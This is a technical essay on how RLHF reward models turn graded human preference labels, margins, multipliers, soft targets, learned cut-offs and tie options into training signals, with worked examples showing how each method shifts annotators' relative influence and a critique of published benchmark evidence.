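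| Accuracy on held-out helpfulness comparisons (%) | No margin | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| Better | 66.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.3 |
| Average | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.9 |

The gain is largest on pairs with the strongest label, which Touvron and colleagues consider the most important for improving the language model. The average gain is small. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch, so the helpfulness test set had at most about 14,000. At that size, each average has a sampling error of at least 0.4 percentage points, about as large as the average gain. The differences between the three models are somewhat more reliable than this suggests, because all three were tested on the same comparisons.

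Accuracy also depends only on the sign of d. A reward model that scored every chosen response 0.1 above the rejected one would be as accurate as a model that scored it 10 above. Accuracy therefore doesn't measure whether margins made the sizes of the gaps match people's preferences more closely, which was the reason for adding them.

### Shared parameters and reinforcement learning

The sigma(m) rule assumes many labels on one pair and a gap that can take any value. Real reward models share parameters across prompts, and Meta trained its models for only one pass through the data. Under these conditions, how much a label changes the model depends on the gap the model already gives between the two responses.

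When the reward model already scores the chosen response 3 points above the rejected one, a "significantly better" label produces a gradient of size 0.50 and a "negligibly better" label produces one of 0.05, a ratio of about ten. When the chosen response trails by 3, the gradients are almost 1.00 and 0.95. Strong labels therefore have the largest relative advantage on comparisons that the model already predicts correctly, where ordinary training would have nearly stopped.

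The reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so this effect spreads to other prompts. If some annotators say "significantly better" mostly when they reject a rude reply, the model may penalize rudeness more on every prompt, including those where other annotators mildly prefer bluntness. The factor of 1.9 calculated for a single pair does not limit this influence.

Whether wider gaps between scores change the language model's behaviour depends on the last training step. Meta's earlier rounds used only rejection sampling, in which the model writes several responses and developers fine-tune it on the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. Later rounds added proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm for which the size of the reward matters too. Lambert explains that policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO multiply each update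 by a measure of how good the response was.

Under the standard objective with beta = 1, a gap of 0.69 turns even odds between two responses into 67 to 33, and a gap of 3.00 turns them into 95 to 5. If all the gaps had grown by the same factor, a developer could reverse the change by rescaling the scores. Meta rescaled the scores before PPO by whitening them, which gives them a standard average and spread.

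But margins stretch the gaps unevenly. In the table of label shares, a margin of 3 multiplies the gap by almost 8 when 55% of labels favour X, but by only 2.3 when 90% do. Even after rescaling, closely contested pairs would have larger gaps relative to settled ones than they would without a margin. Touvron and colleagues noted the general problem that PPO can be sensitive to changes in the distribution of rewards, and they recommended further work on calibrating them.

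### Llama 3 drops the margin

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta removed the margin from Llama 3's reward model loss because it helped less as the amount of data grew. The paper gives no figures for this. The benefit may have shrunk because larger datasets convey some of the same information through annotator agreement. Annotators agreed more often on pairs with clearly different responses, so enough binary labels would produce wider score gaps for those pairs anyway.

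Other evidence on the effect of data size is mixed. Amini and colleagues tested margins in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They found that margins helped most when comparisons were scarce. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, also used DPO, with margins taken from AI judges' scores. A model trained with these margins beat one trained without them on 60% of prompts with 7,500 comparisons each, and on 61% with about 60,000. The benefit showed no sign of declining with more data, but both datasets are much smaller than Meta's. Lambert reports that most developers still reduce strength labels to which response was preferred, and that margins never became standard practice.

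Llama 3's annotators still marked four levels of strength, with "marginally better" as the weakest. Meta then used these labels as a filter, training only on comparisons marked "significantly better" or "better". This filter was stricter than Anthropic's, and filtering can affect annotator weight far more than the margin did. In the running example, it removes B's and C's "slightly better" labels, so X wins instead of losing.

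The filter creates a different incentive to exaggerate. Changing a label from "slightly better" to "better" raises its weight from zero to full, and raising it further to "significantly better" adds nothing. An annotator who habitually labels clear differences "slightly better" has no influence on the reward model.

### Margins from comparing two preferences

Chittepu and colleagues propose a way to get margins without strength labels. Their starting point is that people who agree on which response is better often give inconsistent ratings of how much better it is. So a labeller looks at two completed comparisons, which may concern different prompts, and says which preference is stronger. The reward gap for the weaker preference then becomes the margin for the stronger one. If d_s and d_w are the two gaps, each measured as chosen minus rejected, the loss is

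−log sigma(d_s − d_w).

Training treats d_w as a fixed number because the model could otherwise reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. The version Chittepu and colleagues tested also limits the margin to between 0 and 10 and calculates it from a slowly updated copy of the model, because unrestricted margins made training unstable.

Weight also depends on which pairs of preferences the labeller sees, because only the stronger preference in each pair trains the model. In one version of the experiment, the researchers drew twice as many random pairs as there were preferences. A preference of median strength would then train the model about twice, one near the top about four times, and one near the bottom almost never. Chittepu and colleagues point out that this resembles multiplying the loss on strong preferences. In another version, the researchers compared each preference with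 two weaker ones, so that almost all preferences trained the model equally often.

With labels derived from AI judges' scores, the random version beat ordinary DPO on 62.4% of prompts, according to a separate reward model. Using margins taken directly from the scores gave 61.3%, a difference within the margin of error. The version with equal representation won on 57.8%, although it predicted held-out choices more accurately (80% against 71%). In a smaller experiment, GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI language model, judged which preferences were stronger. The random version won on 62.2% of prompts in that experiment, compared with 56.9% for margins taken directly from the scores.

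Chittepu and colleagues say that such comparisons are more reliably calibrated across annotators than ratings are. They cite earlier research on comparative judgments in other tasks. Their own experiments used no human labels, so the results do not test the claim.

When one person judges their own preferences, the method removes the effect of how they use the scale, because a habit of saying "significantly better" doesn't matter if nobody asks for that label. But the answers only rank that person's preferences against each other, so they don't show whether one person's preferences are stronger than another's.

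A labeller could compare the strength of different people's preferences. In the running example, suppose the labeller judges A's preference stronger than B's and C's, and B's slightly stronger than C's. A's preference then trains the model twice, B's once, and C's never. When d is positive, B's and C's gaps are negative, so every margin is 0. The pushes balance when 2 sigma(−d) = sigma(d), which gives d = 0.69. X wins by as much as Y won under binary labels, but only because the labeller decided that A cares more than B or C.

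The researchers instead instructed GPT-4.1-mini to treat the chosen response in each comparison as the better one and to pick the comparison with the larger discrepancy between chosen and rejected. This puts all the comparisons on one judge's scale, but it measures how different the responses seem to that judge, which may have little to do with how much the original annotators cared. A human labeller who would have chosen the rejected response has no good answer to such a question. The closest option is to say they cannot tell which preference is stronger, and the researchers discarded those answers.

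## HelpSteer2-Preference: strength levels as loss multipliers and as learned thresholds

NVIDIA released HelpSteer2-Preference in 2024. Its annotators graded the strength of their preferences, much as Meta's had. The data are public, so researchers inside and outside the company have trained reward models on the same labels with different losses. A strength label can set a margin, as in Llama 2, multiply the loss, set a target probability, or mark an interval whose boundaries the model learns. The choice of loss can change which response wins in the running example.

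### Written definitions of preference strength

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators read a prompt with two responses, scored each response from 1 to 5 on several qualities, and then compared the two. They chose a number from −3 (the first response is "much better") to 3 (the second is "much better"), with ±1 for "slightly better" and ±2 for "better". The researchers left out zero so that annotators would look harder at small differences instead of avoiding a choice. Annotators could also say that neither response was valid, and the researchers excluded those answers. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, gave each task to three to five annotators, who worked independently.

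The guidelines tie each strength to a kind of difference between the responses. An annotator should choose "much better" if, for example, one response is correct and the other isn't, and "slightly better" if the difference is minor or a matter of personal preference. This gives the labels a shared meaning that doesn't depend on how strongly anyone feels, but annotators who follow the guidelines can't report strong preferences on matters of taste. If both responses are accurate, but one is blunt and the other flattering, an annotator who strongly dislikes flattery should still call the blunt one only "slightly better".

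Annotators who see no difference between two responses must pick the shorter one. Their labels look the same as those from annotators who mildly prefer it, so even indifferent annotators add weight to shorter responses.

### How the cleaning removes disagreement

Before training, the researchers combined each task's labels into one by averaging the three closest to one another and rounding to the nearest whole number. They dropped the 10% of tasks where those three labels spanned more than two points. For example, the closest three of −3, −1, 2 and 3 are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points. They also dropped the 22% of remaining tasks whose average rounded to zero, as it does for −1, −1 and 1. That left 7,118 comparisons, roughly 70% of the original tasks.

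Wang and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It penalises a disagreement between −3 and 3 far more than one between −1 and 1. The raw labels scored 0.489. Keeping the most similar labels and dropping samples whose labels were still widely spread raised this to 0.843, and dropping the zeros raised it to 0.878. But discarding labels that disagree raises agreement even if every label was honest, so the increase is weak evidence that the remaining labels are more accurate.

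In every comparison that survives the rules, all the kept labels favour the same response. The scale has no zero, so labels on opposite sides are at least two points apart, and exactly two only if they are −1 and 1. If the three kept labels point in different directions, the task therefore passes the spread test only when all three are "slightly better" labels. Their average is then 1/3 or −1/3, which rounds to zero, so the task is still removed.

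In the running example, suppose X is the first response. A, who strongly prefers X, answers −3, while B and C, who mildly prefer Y, answer 1. These labels span four points, so the cleaning deletes the task. If A had answered −1, the average would have rounded to zero and the task would also have been deleted. A can therefore get the comparison deleted, but can't make X win by exaggerating. That is useful if A is trying to sway the result, but the cleaning also deletes the task if A's strong preference is real.

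With more annotators, a minority's labels can drop out while the comparison stays in the data. If two more people join and mildly prefer Y, the three closest labels are all 1, and the reward model learns that Y is slightly better. If both newcomers answer −3 instead, B's and C's labels drop out and X enters the data as "much better".

An annotator who agrees with the others on the direction can still raise a task's strength by exaggerating. If three annotators all answer 1, the task gets strength 1. If one of them answers 3 instead, the average is 1.67 and the task gets strength 2. A fourth annotator who answers 1 would bring the strength back to 1, because the three closest labels would all be 1.

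Whether the cleaning is a good idea depends on why annotators disagree. If one of them missed a factual error, dropping the outlying label makes sense. In the technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple says its graders disagreed on about 20–30% of a random sample of its preference data, usually on prompts that were subjective, difficult or obscure. If NVIDIA's annotators behaved similarly, the cleaning removed differences of taste as well as mistakes on hard questions.

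### Counting a strong label three times

Wang and colleagues introduced a scaled loss,

−m log sigma(d),

where d is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's and m is 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strength label. They liken this to repeated sampling, as if stronger comparisons appeared more often in the training data. A "much better" label has the same effect on the loss as three "slightly better" labels for the same response.

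For a single pair, let W_X be the sum of the multipliers on labels for X, and W_Y the sum for Y. With d now X's score minus Y's, the slopes cancel when

d = log(W_X / W_Y).

This is the log-odds formula for forced choice, with multipliers in place of votes. If each annotator's label in the running example entered the loss separately, A's label would count 3 and B's and C's labels 1 each, so d = log(3/2) = 0.41 and X would win. Under the margin loss, Y won by 1.03, because one label could never outweigh two opposing labels.

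The two losses also respond differently to the current reward gap. For a "much better" label, the scaled loss has a gradient of size 0.14 when the chosen response is already 3 points ahead and 2.86 when it is 3 points behind. With a margin of 3, the margin loss has gradients of 0.50 and almost 1.00 at the same gaps. The scaled loss therefore concentrates much more on pairs the model ranks wrongly. It also gives "much better" exactly three times the weight of "slightly better" at any reward gap.

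A lone dissenter gains far more from exaggerating here than under the margin loss. If all three annotators say "slightly better", d is −0.69. If A alone switches to "much better", d rises to 0.41 and X wins. B can then reverse the result by switching too, which gives d = log(3/4) = −0.29. If C also switches, d returns to −0.69, the same as in an unweighted vote. Every annotator has a reason to use the strongest label, and if they all do, the strength labels contain no information.

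NVIDIA's multiplier, however, was the rounded average after cleaning, so it weighted tasks instead of individual labels. An annotator's weight in the actual reward model depends first on agreeing with others, since dissent leads to deletion, and then on how strong the group's labels are. People who mostly judge pairs with clear errors count for more per task than people who mostly judge questions of style.

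### What the benchmark results support

Wang and colleagues tested the losses on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each contain a better and a worse response. A reward model passes a task if it scores the better response higher. They trained some models from a general language model and others from a reward model that had already learned to predict helpfulness scores.

| Loss | RewardBench, from a language model | RewardBench, from the helpfulness model |
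|---|---|---|
| Regular | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin (1, 2 or 3) | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The helpfulness model alone scored 93.0. The researchers concluded that scores and comparisons work about equally well, as long as the loss makes full use of preference strength.

The scaled loss scored 1.2 points higher than the other two in the first column. Sampling error on a benchmark of this size is about half a point for each model, so the difference is probably not just chance. But the researchers tried three learning rates and reported the checkpoint with the best RewardBench score, which makes all of these figures somewhat optimistic. Compared with the regular loss, the scaled loss scored 3.2 points higher on difficult chat comparisons but 1.9 points lower on reasoning.

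Even a reliable gain would not show that the multipliers measure how much people care. Wang and colleagues point out that annotators make more mistakes when the difference between responses is slight. Giving those labels less weight would then improve accuracy simply because more of them are wrong.

Their test of the cleaning has the same limitation, because RewardBench designates one response in each pair as better and so can't show any harm from dropping a legitimate minority preference. The best scaled model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.7 when they kept the tasks with wide spreads, and to 92.3 when they also used every label instead of the closest three, which they took as support for the cleaning. RewardBench has since lost most of its use for comparing strong reward models. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report that the best ones already exceed 95% and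 that some of its tasks contain giveaways, such as differently formatted answers to mathematics problems.

### The same labels from different annotators

That paper also introduces a dataset more than four times as large, with 40,476 comparisons from over 6,400 annotators. NVIDIA kept the seven answer options, the scaled loss and nearly the same cleaning rules, but a single "neither valid" label now removes the whole task.

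In the larger dataset, strength labels differ between groups of annotators. Scale AI's annotators handled general, science and coding tasks, where the combined labels cluster near −2 and 2. Another company, Translated, handled tasks in languages other than English, where the labels cluster near zero. The standard deviation of the labels is 2.04 on general tasks and 1.70 on multilingual ones.

The researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgments. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts were easier, so the responses differed less. They took those prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT from before April 2023.

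Neither explanation alone fits all the data. Scale AI also supplied the labels for the 2024 dataset, which cluster near zero. The coding prompts came from ShareGPT too, yet their labels cluster near −2 and 2. Perhaps coding errors are more clear-cut, or Scale AI changed its instructions between the projects, but the published distributions aren't enough to tell.

If responses to the general tasks really differed more, the larger multipliers are what the scaled loss is meant to produce. But if Scale AI's annotators merely used stronger words for similar differences, their judgments count for more in any model trained on both sets. Comparing the two groups on the same responses would distinguish these explanations.

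### Strength labels as target probabilities

Apple's researchers took another approach for the language models they released in 2024. They treated each strength label as a probability for the reward model to match, which is known as a soft label. As Afsharrad and colleagues set out the method, the loss is

−p log sigma(d) − (1 − p) log sigma(−d),

where d is again the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The target p is 0.95 for "significantly better", 0.85 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.65 for "negligibly better".

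The label pushes d upwards with strength p − sigma(d). At d = 0 this gives the following weights.

| Strength label | Target p | Push at d = 0 | Gap at which the push stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 0.45 | 2.94 |
| Better | 0.85 | 0.35 | 1.73 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.62 |

The strongest label counts three times as much as the weakest and 1.8 times as much as "slightly better". Unlike a margin or a multiplier, a target can shrink a gap that is too large. If the reward model already scores X higher by 2, training on a "slightly better" label for X reduces the gap.

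When several people judge one pair, the fitted sigma(d) is the average of their targets. In the running example, A contributes 0.95 for X, while B and C each contribute 0.25, since a 75% target for Y is a 25% target for X. The average is 0.483, so d = −0.07 and Y barely wins. If B and C had called Y only "negligibly better", the average would be 0.55, so d would be 0.20 and X would win. The developers' choice of targets therefore determines how many mild preferences outweigh a strong one.

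Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) offer a justification for such targets in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. They assume that the numerical labels on a pair average out to the share of the population that prefers the first response, and prove that all sets of answer options that meet this condition, whether two levels or five, give the same expected loss. Finer labels reduce the random error from a limited sample, but with unlimited data the fitted gap would be the same as under forced choice, so strength labels would not change any annotator's long-run influence.

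The assumption fails when people use the words to report their own feelings. On a five-level scale where "better" is 1 and "slightly better" is 0.75, A contributes 1 and B and C contribute 0.25 each. The average is 0.5, although only one of the three annotators prefers X.

Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. This would give the words a common unit, but annotators would then be forecasting other people's choices. If A knows that only a third of people prefer X, A's honest answer now favours Y. Three accurate forecasts of one third give d = −0.69, which is the majority result, and the strength of A's own preference no longer affects d.

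A developer with several labels per pair can also directly measure the share of annotators who chose a response. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses this share as the soft label. The running example again gives −0.69. Unlike NVIDIA's cleaning, this method keeps the disagreement in the training data, and a pair with five annotators counts no more than a pair with three.

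### Learning the cut-offs from the labels

Afsharrad and colleagues object to multipliers and target probabilities for the same reason they object to hand-set margins. They instead propose ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. They assume that an annotator perceives the reward gap plus some random noise, and that fixed cut-offs divide the range of perceived gaps into intervals, one for each label. Training estimates the cut-offs and the rewards together.

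In the version that performed best, the same cut-offs apply in both directions. Call them t1, t2 and t3, from smallest to largest, and let d be X's score minus Y's. The probabilities of the labels for X are then

P(much better) = sigma(d − t3),

P(better) = sigma(d − t2) − sigma(d − t3),

P(slightly better) = sigma(d − t1) − sigma(d − t2).

The labels for Y follow by symmetry, and a middle interval from −t1 to t1 covers label 0. Annotators could not give that label themselves. It comes from tasks whose average rounded to zero, which NVIDIA dropped and Afsharrad and colleagues kept. The seven probabilities add up to 1, unlike those implied by Llama 2's margins.

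The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the observed label. For "much better" this is −log sigma(d − t3), exactly the margin loss with a learned margin. For a label whose interval runs from a to b, the upward push works out as

sigma(a − d) + sigma(b − d) − 1,

which is zero when d is halfway between a and b. So a "slightly better" label pulls the gap towards the middle of its interval, from either side.

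In the running example, the winner depends on the cut-offs. With cut-offs of 0.5, 1.5 and 3, one "much better" label outweighs two "slightly better" labels, and X wins by 0.09. With cut-offs of 1, 2 and 3, Y wins by 0.38. Since the cut-offs come from everyone's labels, how other annotators use these words on other prompts can decide which response wins here.

The next table uses the first set of cut-offs and shows what happens when people exaggerate. "Strongest" stands for "much better" or "significantly better".

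| A's label for X | Labels for Y | Scaled loss | Soft labels | Cut-offs 0.5, 1.5 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | Both slightly better | −0.69 | −0.34 | −0.37 |
| Strongest | Both slightly better | +0.41 | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Strongest | B strongest, C slightly better | −0.29 | −0.34 | −0.83 |
| Strongest | Both strongest | −0.69 | −0.62 | −3.00 |

Annotators who exaggerate move the result in their favour under all three methods. With cut-offs, exaggerating helps B and C more than A, as it did under the margin loss, because "much better" has no upper limit.

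### What fixes the unit, and how well the method works

Some choices must still be made by hand when the cut-offs are learned. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training label already falls in its correct interval, multiplying all the rewards and cut-offs by the same number above 1 lowers the loss, so training has no finite solution. In their experiments without a correction, the cut-offs kept growing throughout training.

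They therefore add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared cut-offs, which stops the growth. A stronger penalty gave somewhat smaller rewards, so the size of a reward gap depends partly on the penalty's strength, which they tuned separately for each model and dataset.

On RewardBench, when their ordinal model scored the wrong response higher, it did so by 0.50 on average, compared with 3.83 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. They interpret the difference as a sign of better calibration. Some of it may instead reflect a smaller reward scale, since the penalty holds down all the ordinal model's rewards and the Bradley-Terry model had no such penalty.

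Predicting strength labels is the most direct test of the method. On 448 held-out tasks, the ordinal model's predictions were off by 1.06 levels on average. For the models whose cut-offs were fitted after training, the average error was 1.73 levels with soft labels, 2.18 with margins and 2.67 with the scaled loss.

The ordinal model clearly did best, but all three alternatives did worse than always guessing 0, which would give an average error of about 1.4, calculated from the label distribution NVIDIA published. Overfitting is a likely reason. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that a reward model trained on comparisons overfits after more than one pass through this dataset, and Afsharrad and colleagues made five passes in this experiment. Cut-offs that suit the exaggerated gaps on familiar tasks would then fit new tasks badly.

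The benchmark results are mixed. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three base models on each of NVIDIA's two datasets and got the following average scores on RewardBench.

| Dataset and base model | Margin | Scaled | Soft labels | Learned cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | **84.3** |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | **80.0** | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | **80.7** | 76.8 |
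| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | **80.7** |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | **75.6** | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | **76.4** |

Learned cut-offs came first in three of the six rows here and in four of six on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark. The scaled loss beat the margin loss in five of the six rows here but in only two of six on RM-Bench, so NVIDIA's finding that the scaled loss works better doesn't hold generally.

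### Two annotators with the same preference and different words

Learned cut-offs describe how a group of annotators uses the labels on average, so they don't correct for differences within the group. Suppose annotators F and G both prefer X to Y by 2 units. F calls X "much better" because F uses that label for any difference above 1. G uses it only for differences above 5, and calls X "slightly better".

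With shared cut-offs of 0.5, 1.5 and 3, F's label corresponds to a perceived gap above 3 and G's to one between 0.5 and 1.5. Fitting d to G's label alone would give 1, while fitting it to F's alone would make it grow until something stopped it. If the model already had the correct gap of 2, training on G's honest label would lower it, although G prefers X exactly as much as F does.

The effect on weight is clearest when the two disagree. If F prefers X by 2 and G prefers Y by 2, with the same habits as before, a fit that weighted them equally would give d = 0. The fitted gap is instead 1.45, and the model predicts that 81% of people would choose X. Re-estimating the common cut-offs from more data wouldn't fix this, because no single set of cut-offs describes both people. Separate cut-offs for each annotator could, but the training data would have to identify who gave each label and include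 enough labels from each person.

Afsharrad and colleagues tested the effect of what they call systematic shift noise, meant to model annotators who consistently overestimate or underestimate preference strength. They changed between 25% and 100% of the training labels by one level and retrained the ordinal model. Its RewardBench average stayed between 80.8 and 84.6, compared with 84.3 with the original labels, and they concluded that the learned cut-offs absorb systematic biases.

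But the experiment moved each selected label up or down with equal probability, so the errors had no consistent direction and would tend to cancel. It did not shift the labels of particular annotators, and could not have, because each training label was already an average over several people. A one-level shift also can't reverse a preference, because a 1 can only become 0 or 2. The test shows that the method tolerates random errors in strength, but it doesn't cover annotators like F and G. The scores also had no clear relation to the amount of noise, with 80.8 when 75% of labels were shifted and 84.6 when all of them were. That suggests differences of a few points between training runs, including some in the table of benchmark results, can arise by chance.

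A better test would raise every label from, say, a third of the annotators by one level and measure how far the fitted rewards move towards their preferences. This is hard to do with the public data because it requires following each annotator's labels across tasks. According to NVIDIA, the HelpSteer3 release includes individual preferences from up to three annotators per task, each with a score and a short written reason. These are enough to recompute a task's average, but not to tell which labels came from the same person.

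## Letting annotators declare a tie

Neither Meta nor NVIDIA let annotators say that two responses were equally good, and Llama 2's "negligibly better / unsure" label still counted as a vote, with a margin of zero. A tie option lets annotators who see no difference decline to choose. Developers can then drop the tie, count it as half a vote for each response, or give ties their own probability in the model. The option also gives more influence to annotators who never declare a tie, because they cast full votes on pairs where others don't.

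### Dropped ties and half votes

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, showed people two short clips of a simulated agent's behaviour. A person could prefer one clip, call them equally good, or say that they couldn't compare them. The researchers left incomparable pairs out and split the label on equally good ones evenly. If d is again X's score minus Y's, a split label adds

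−½ log sigma(d) − ½ log sigma(−d)

to the loss, which is lowest at d = 0. So a half vote each way isn't an abstention. It pulls the reward gap towards zero, with a strength of 0.38 at d = 2 and never more than 0.5, whereas a full vote can push with a strength of almost 1.

OpenAI later did the same for a model that answered questions by searching the web. Its comparison data recorded preference strength from −1 to 1, but *WebGPT* (2021) reports that the researchers counted 0 as half a vote for each answer and kept only the sign of every other score.

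Being unable to compare two responses is different from finding them equally good. An annotator may find one response more accurate and the other kinder, and not know how to weigh accuracy against kindness. Giving half a vote to each would then pull their scores together, although nobody judged them equal. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) points out that practical methods don't model the two cases separately and instead discard incomparable pairs. Some evaluations do offer a separate option for pairs that people can't judge. The human auditors in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) could choose "Tie" or "Both bad / cannot judge".

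The choice between dropping ties and splitting them may not matter much when the ties are exact. *RENEW* (2026) tested both treatments on models that learn how mazes and puzzles work, and found small effects with no consistent direction. But those labels came from a program that recorded a tie only when two candidates had identical errors. Human annotators may differ in how small a difference must be before they call it a tie.

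### The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models

Statisticians had worked on ties long before RLHF. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set out the two standard extensions of the Bradley-Terry model. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed the first in 1967:

P(X wins) = sigma(d − log theta),

P(Y wins) = sigma(−d − log theta),

P(tie) = (theta² − 1) × P(X wins) × P(Y wins).

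In this model, a judge perceives the gap between two responses with some noise and declares a tie whenever the perceived gap is smaller than a threshold, log theta. When theta = 1, the threshold is zero and the model reduces to the ordinary one.

The loss on a win is therefore Llama 2's margin loss with m = log theta. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, a tie affects training like one full vote for X plus one full vote for Y. It pulls the gap towards zero more strongly than half a vote each way, with a strength of 0.72 rather than 0.38 when d = 2 and theta = 2.

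Roger Davidson's model of 1970 has a different form:

P(X wins) = exp(d) / D,

P(Y wins) = 1 / D,

P(tie) = nu × exp(d/2) / D,

where D = exp(d) + 1 + nu × exp(d/2). (Chen and colleagues use a parameter half as large as nu.) Davidson wanted to keep a principle from the theory of choice, Luce's axiom, under which the odds of X beating Y depend only on their scores. In his model these odds are exp(d) for any nu, so if the model is right, dropping ties still gives the correct gap with enough data. Under Rao-Kupper it doesn't. With theta = 5 and a true gap of 1, the annotators who do choose are so lopsided that fitting their votes alone gives a gap of 1.64.

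The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models each have a single tie parameter, theta and nu respectively. At theta = 2 or nu = 1, two equally good responses tie one time in three. Chen and colleagues assumed that such responses tie half the time, which corresponds to theta = 3. Because the parameter is the same for every annotator and every prompt, Rao-Kupper gives everyone the same zone of indifference, which at theta = 2 covers perceived gaps of up to 0.69 in either direction. Davidson's model has no explicit threshold, but it also treats everyone as equally likely to declare a tie at a given gap.

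People probably don't all have the same threshold for declaring a tie. *iSplit LBI* (2019) estimates a personal threshold for each user. This requires knowing who gave each answer, as do personal cut-offs for strength labels.

There is little reason to expect one value of the tie parameter to suit every kind of prompt. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) notes that different values suit different applications, and a reward model's training data may include both poetry and arithmetic.

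### What refusing to tie is worth

In a variant of the running example, A picks X, while B and C, who each prefer Y by only 1 unit of utility, declare a tie.

If developers drop the ties, only A's label remains, and d grows until something stops it. With half votes, X gets two votes out of three and d = log 2 = 0.69. Under Rao-Kupper with theta = 2, A's vote and the two ties amount to three votes for X and two for Y, each with a margin of log 2. The pushes balance when

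3 sigma(log 2 − d) = 2 sigma(log 2 + d),

which gives d = 0.60. Davidson's model is fitted when the predicted probability of a win for X, plus half the probability of a tie, equals X's share of the votes with ties split. With nu = 1 and a share of two thirds, d = 1.04.

| A | B | C | Ties dropped | Half votes | Rao-Kupper, theta = 2 | Davidson, nu = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Tie | Tie | No limit | +0.69 | +0.60 | +1.04 |
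| X | Y | Tie | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | Y | Y | −0.69 | −0.69 | −1.01 | −1.04 |

For a single pair, ties can shrink the gap, but the response that more people picked outright wins under all four treatments. If one person picks X and a hundred declare a tie, X still wins, by 0.02 when ties count as half votes.

Annotators can therefore exaggerate by refusing to declare a tie. If B stops declaring ties and picks Y, A's lead disappears. If C does the same, Y wins. A can't counter this, because A already casts a full vote. As with noisy forced choices, annotators with mild preferences gain, and they do so without misstating which response they like better.

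An annotator who picks a side out of habit gains the same extra weight as one who does so strategically. Suppose two annotators have equally mild and opposite preferences, but the first declares a tie and the second always picks a side. If a tie counts as half a vote for each response, the reward gap is log 3 = 1.10 towards the second annotator's choice, although a fair compromise would be zero.

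A tie option also shifts weight when everyone uses it as intended. If the gaps are the original +4, −1 and −1, and each annotator answers at random with the Rao-Kupper probabilities for their own gap, the fitted gap is 0.03 without ties, 0.10 with theta = 2 and 0.48 with theta = 5. B and C each declare a tie 27% of the time at theta = 2 and 58% at theta = 5, while A nearly always picks X. So telling annotators to call small differences a tie gives strong preferences more influence, somewhat as discarding weak labels does. But an annotator with a mild preference gains more by ignoring the instruction as the zone of indifference widens.

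### How leaving ties out shrinks the gap

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, brought the Rao-Kupper model to reward modelling for language models. They ask what happens if people really follow it but the interface offers no tie. They assume that annotators who would have declared a tie pick a response at random. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit then gives the gap

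d_fit = d + log[(2 theta + (1 + theta²) exp(−d)) / (1 + theta² + 2 theta exp(−d))],

where d is the true gap. The added term always has the opposite sign to d, so fitted gaps are too small. Its size never exceeds log((1 + theta²) / (2 theta)), which is 0.22 for theta = 2 and 0.96 for theta = 5. With theta = 5, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.58 and a true gap of 2 becomes 1.30.

With unlimited data, counting a tie as half a vote for each response shrinks the gap as much as picking one at random, because a random pick gives each response half a vote on average. Whether this shrinkage is a bias is debatable. The smaller gap correctly predicts how often annotators who must choose will choose X, but it underestimates the difference they perceive. The shrinkage doesn't change the sign of d, but reinforcement learning also responds to the size of d.

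In their simulation, which used a known reward and labels drawn from the Rao-Kupper model, modelling ties lowered the average error in the gap slightly, by 0.021 for theta = 2, 0.024 for theta = 5 and 0.035 for theta = 10. These reductions are far below the theoretical maximum, which is 1.62 for theta = 10.

The researchers then used DPO to correct for the shrinkage on Anthropic's forced-choice data. The correction acts like a margin that depends on the current gap. For a very small language model, with 160 million parameters, accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 53.3% to 55.8% with theta = 2, 60.4% with theta = 5 and 59.6% with theta = 10. The baseline is close to guessing, so the improvement may be weak evidence about stronger models. A model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained with theta = 5, beat ordinary DPO in 55.8% of decided comparisons with Llama 3 as the judge and 53.7% with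 Qwen2.

Anthropic's data had no ties, so for their last experiment Liu, Ge and Zhu used the same two language models to label pairs in which both responses were equally good. Among more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labeled 847 as ties and Qwen2 labeled 3,553. Training with the tie model did increasingly well against ordinary DPO as the share of ties in the training data rose, and it was clearly better when the data contained only ties.

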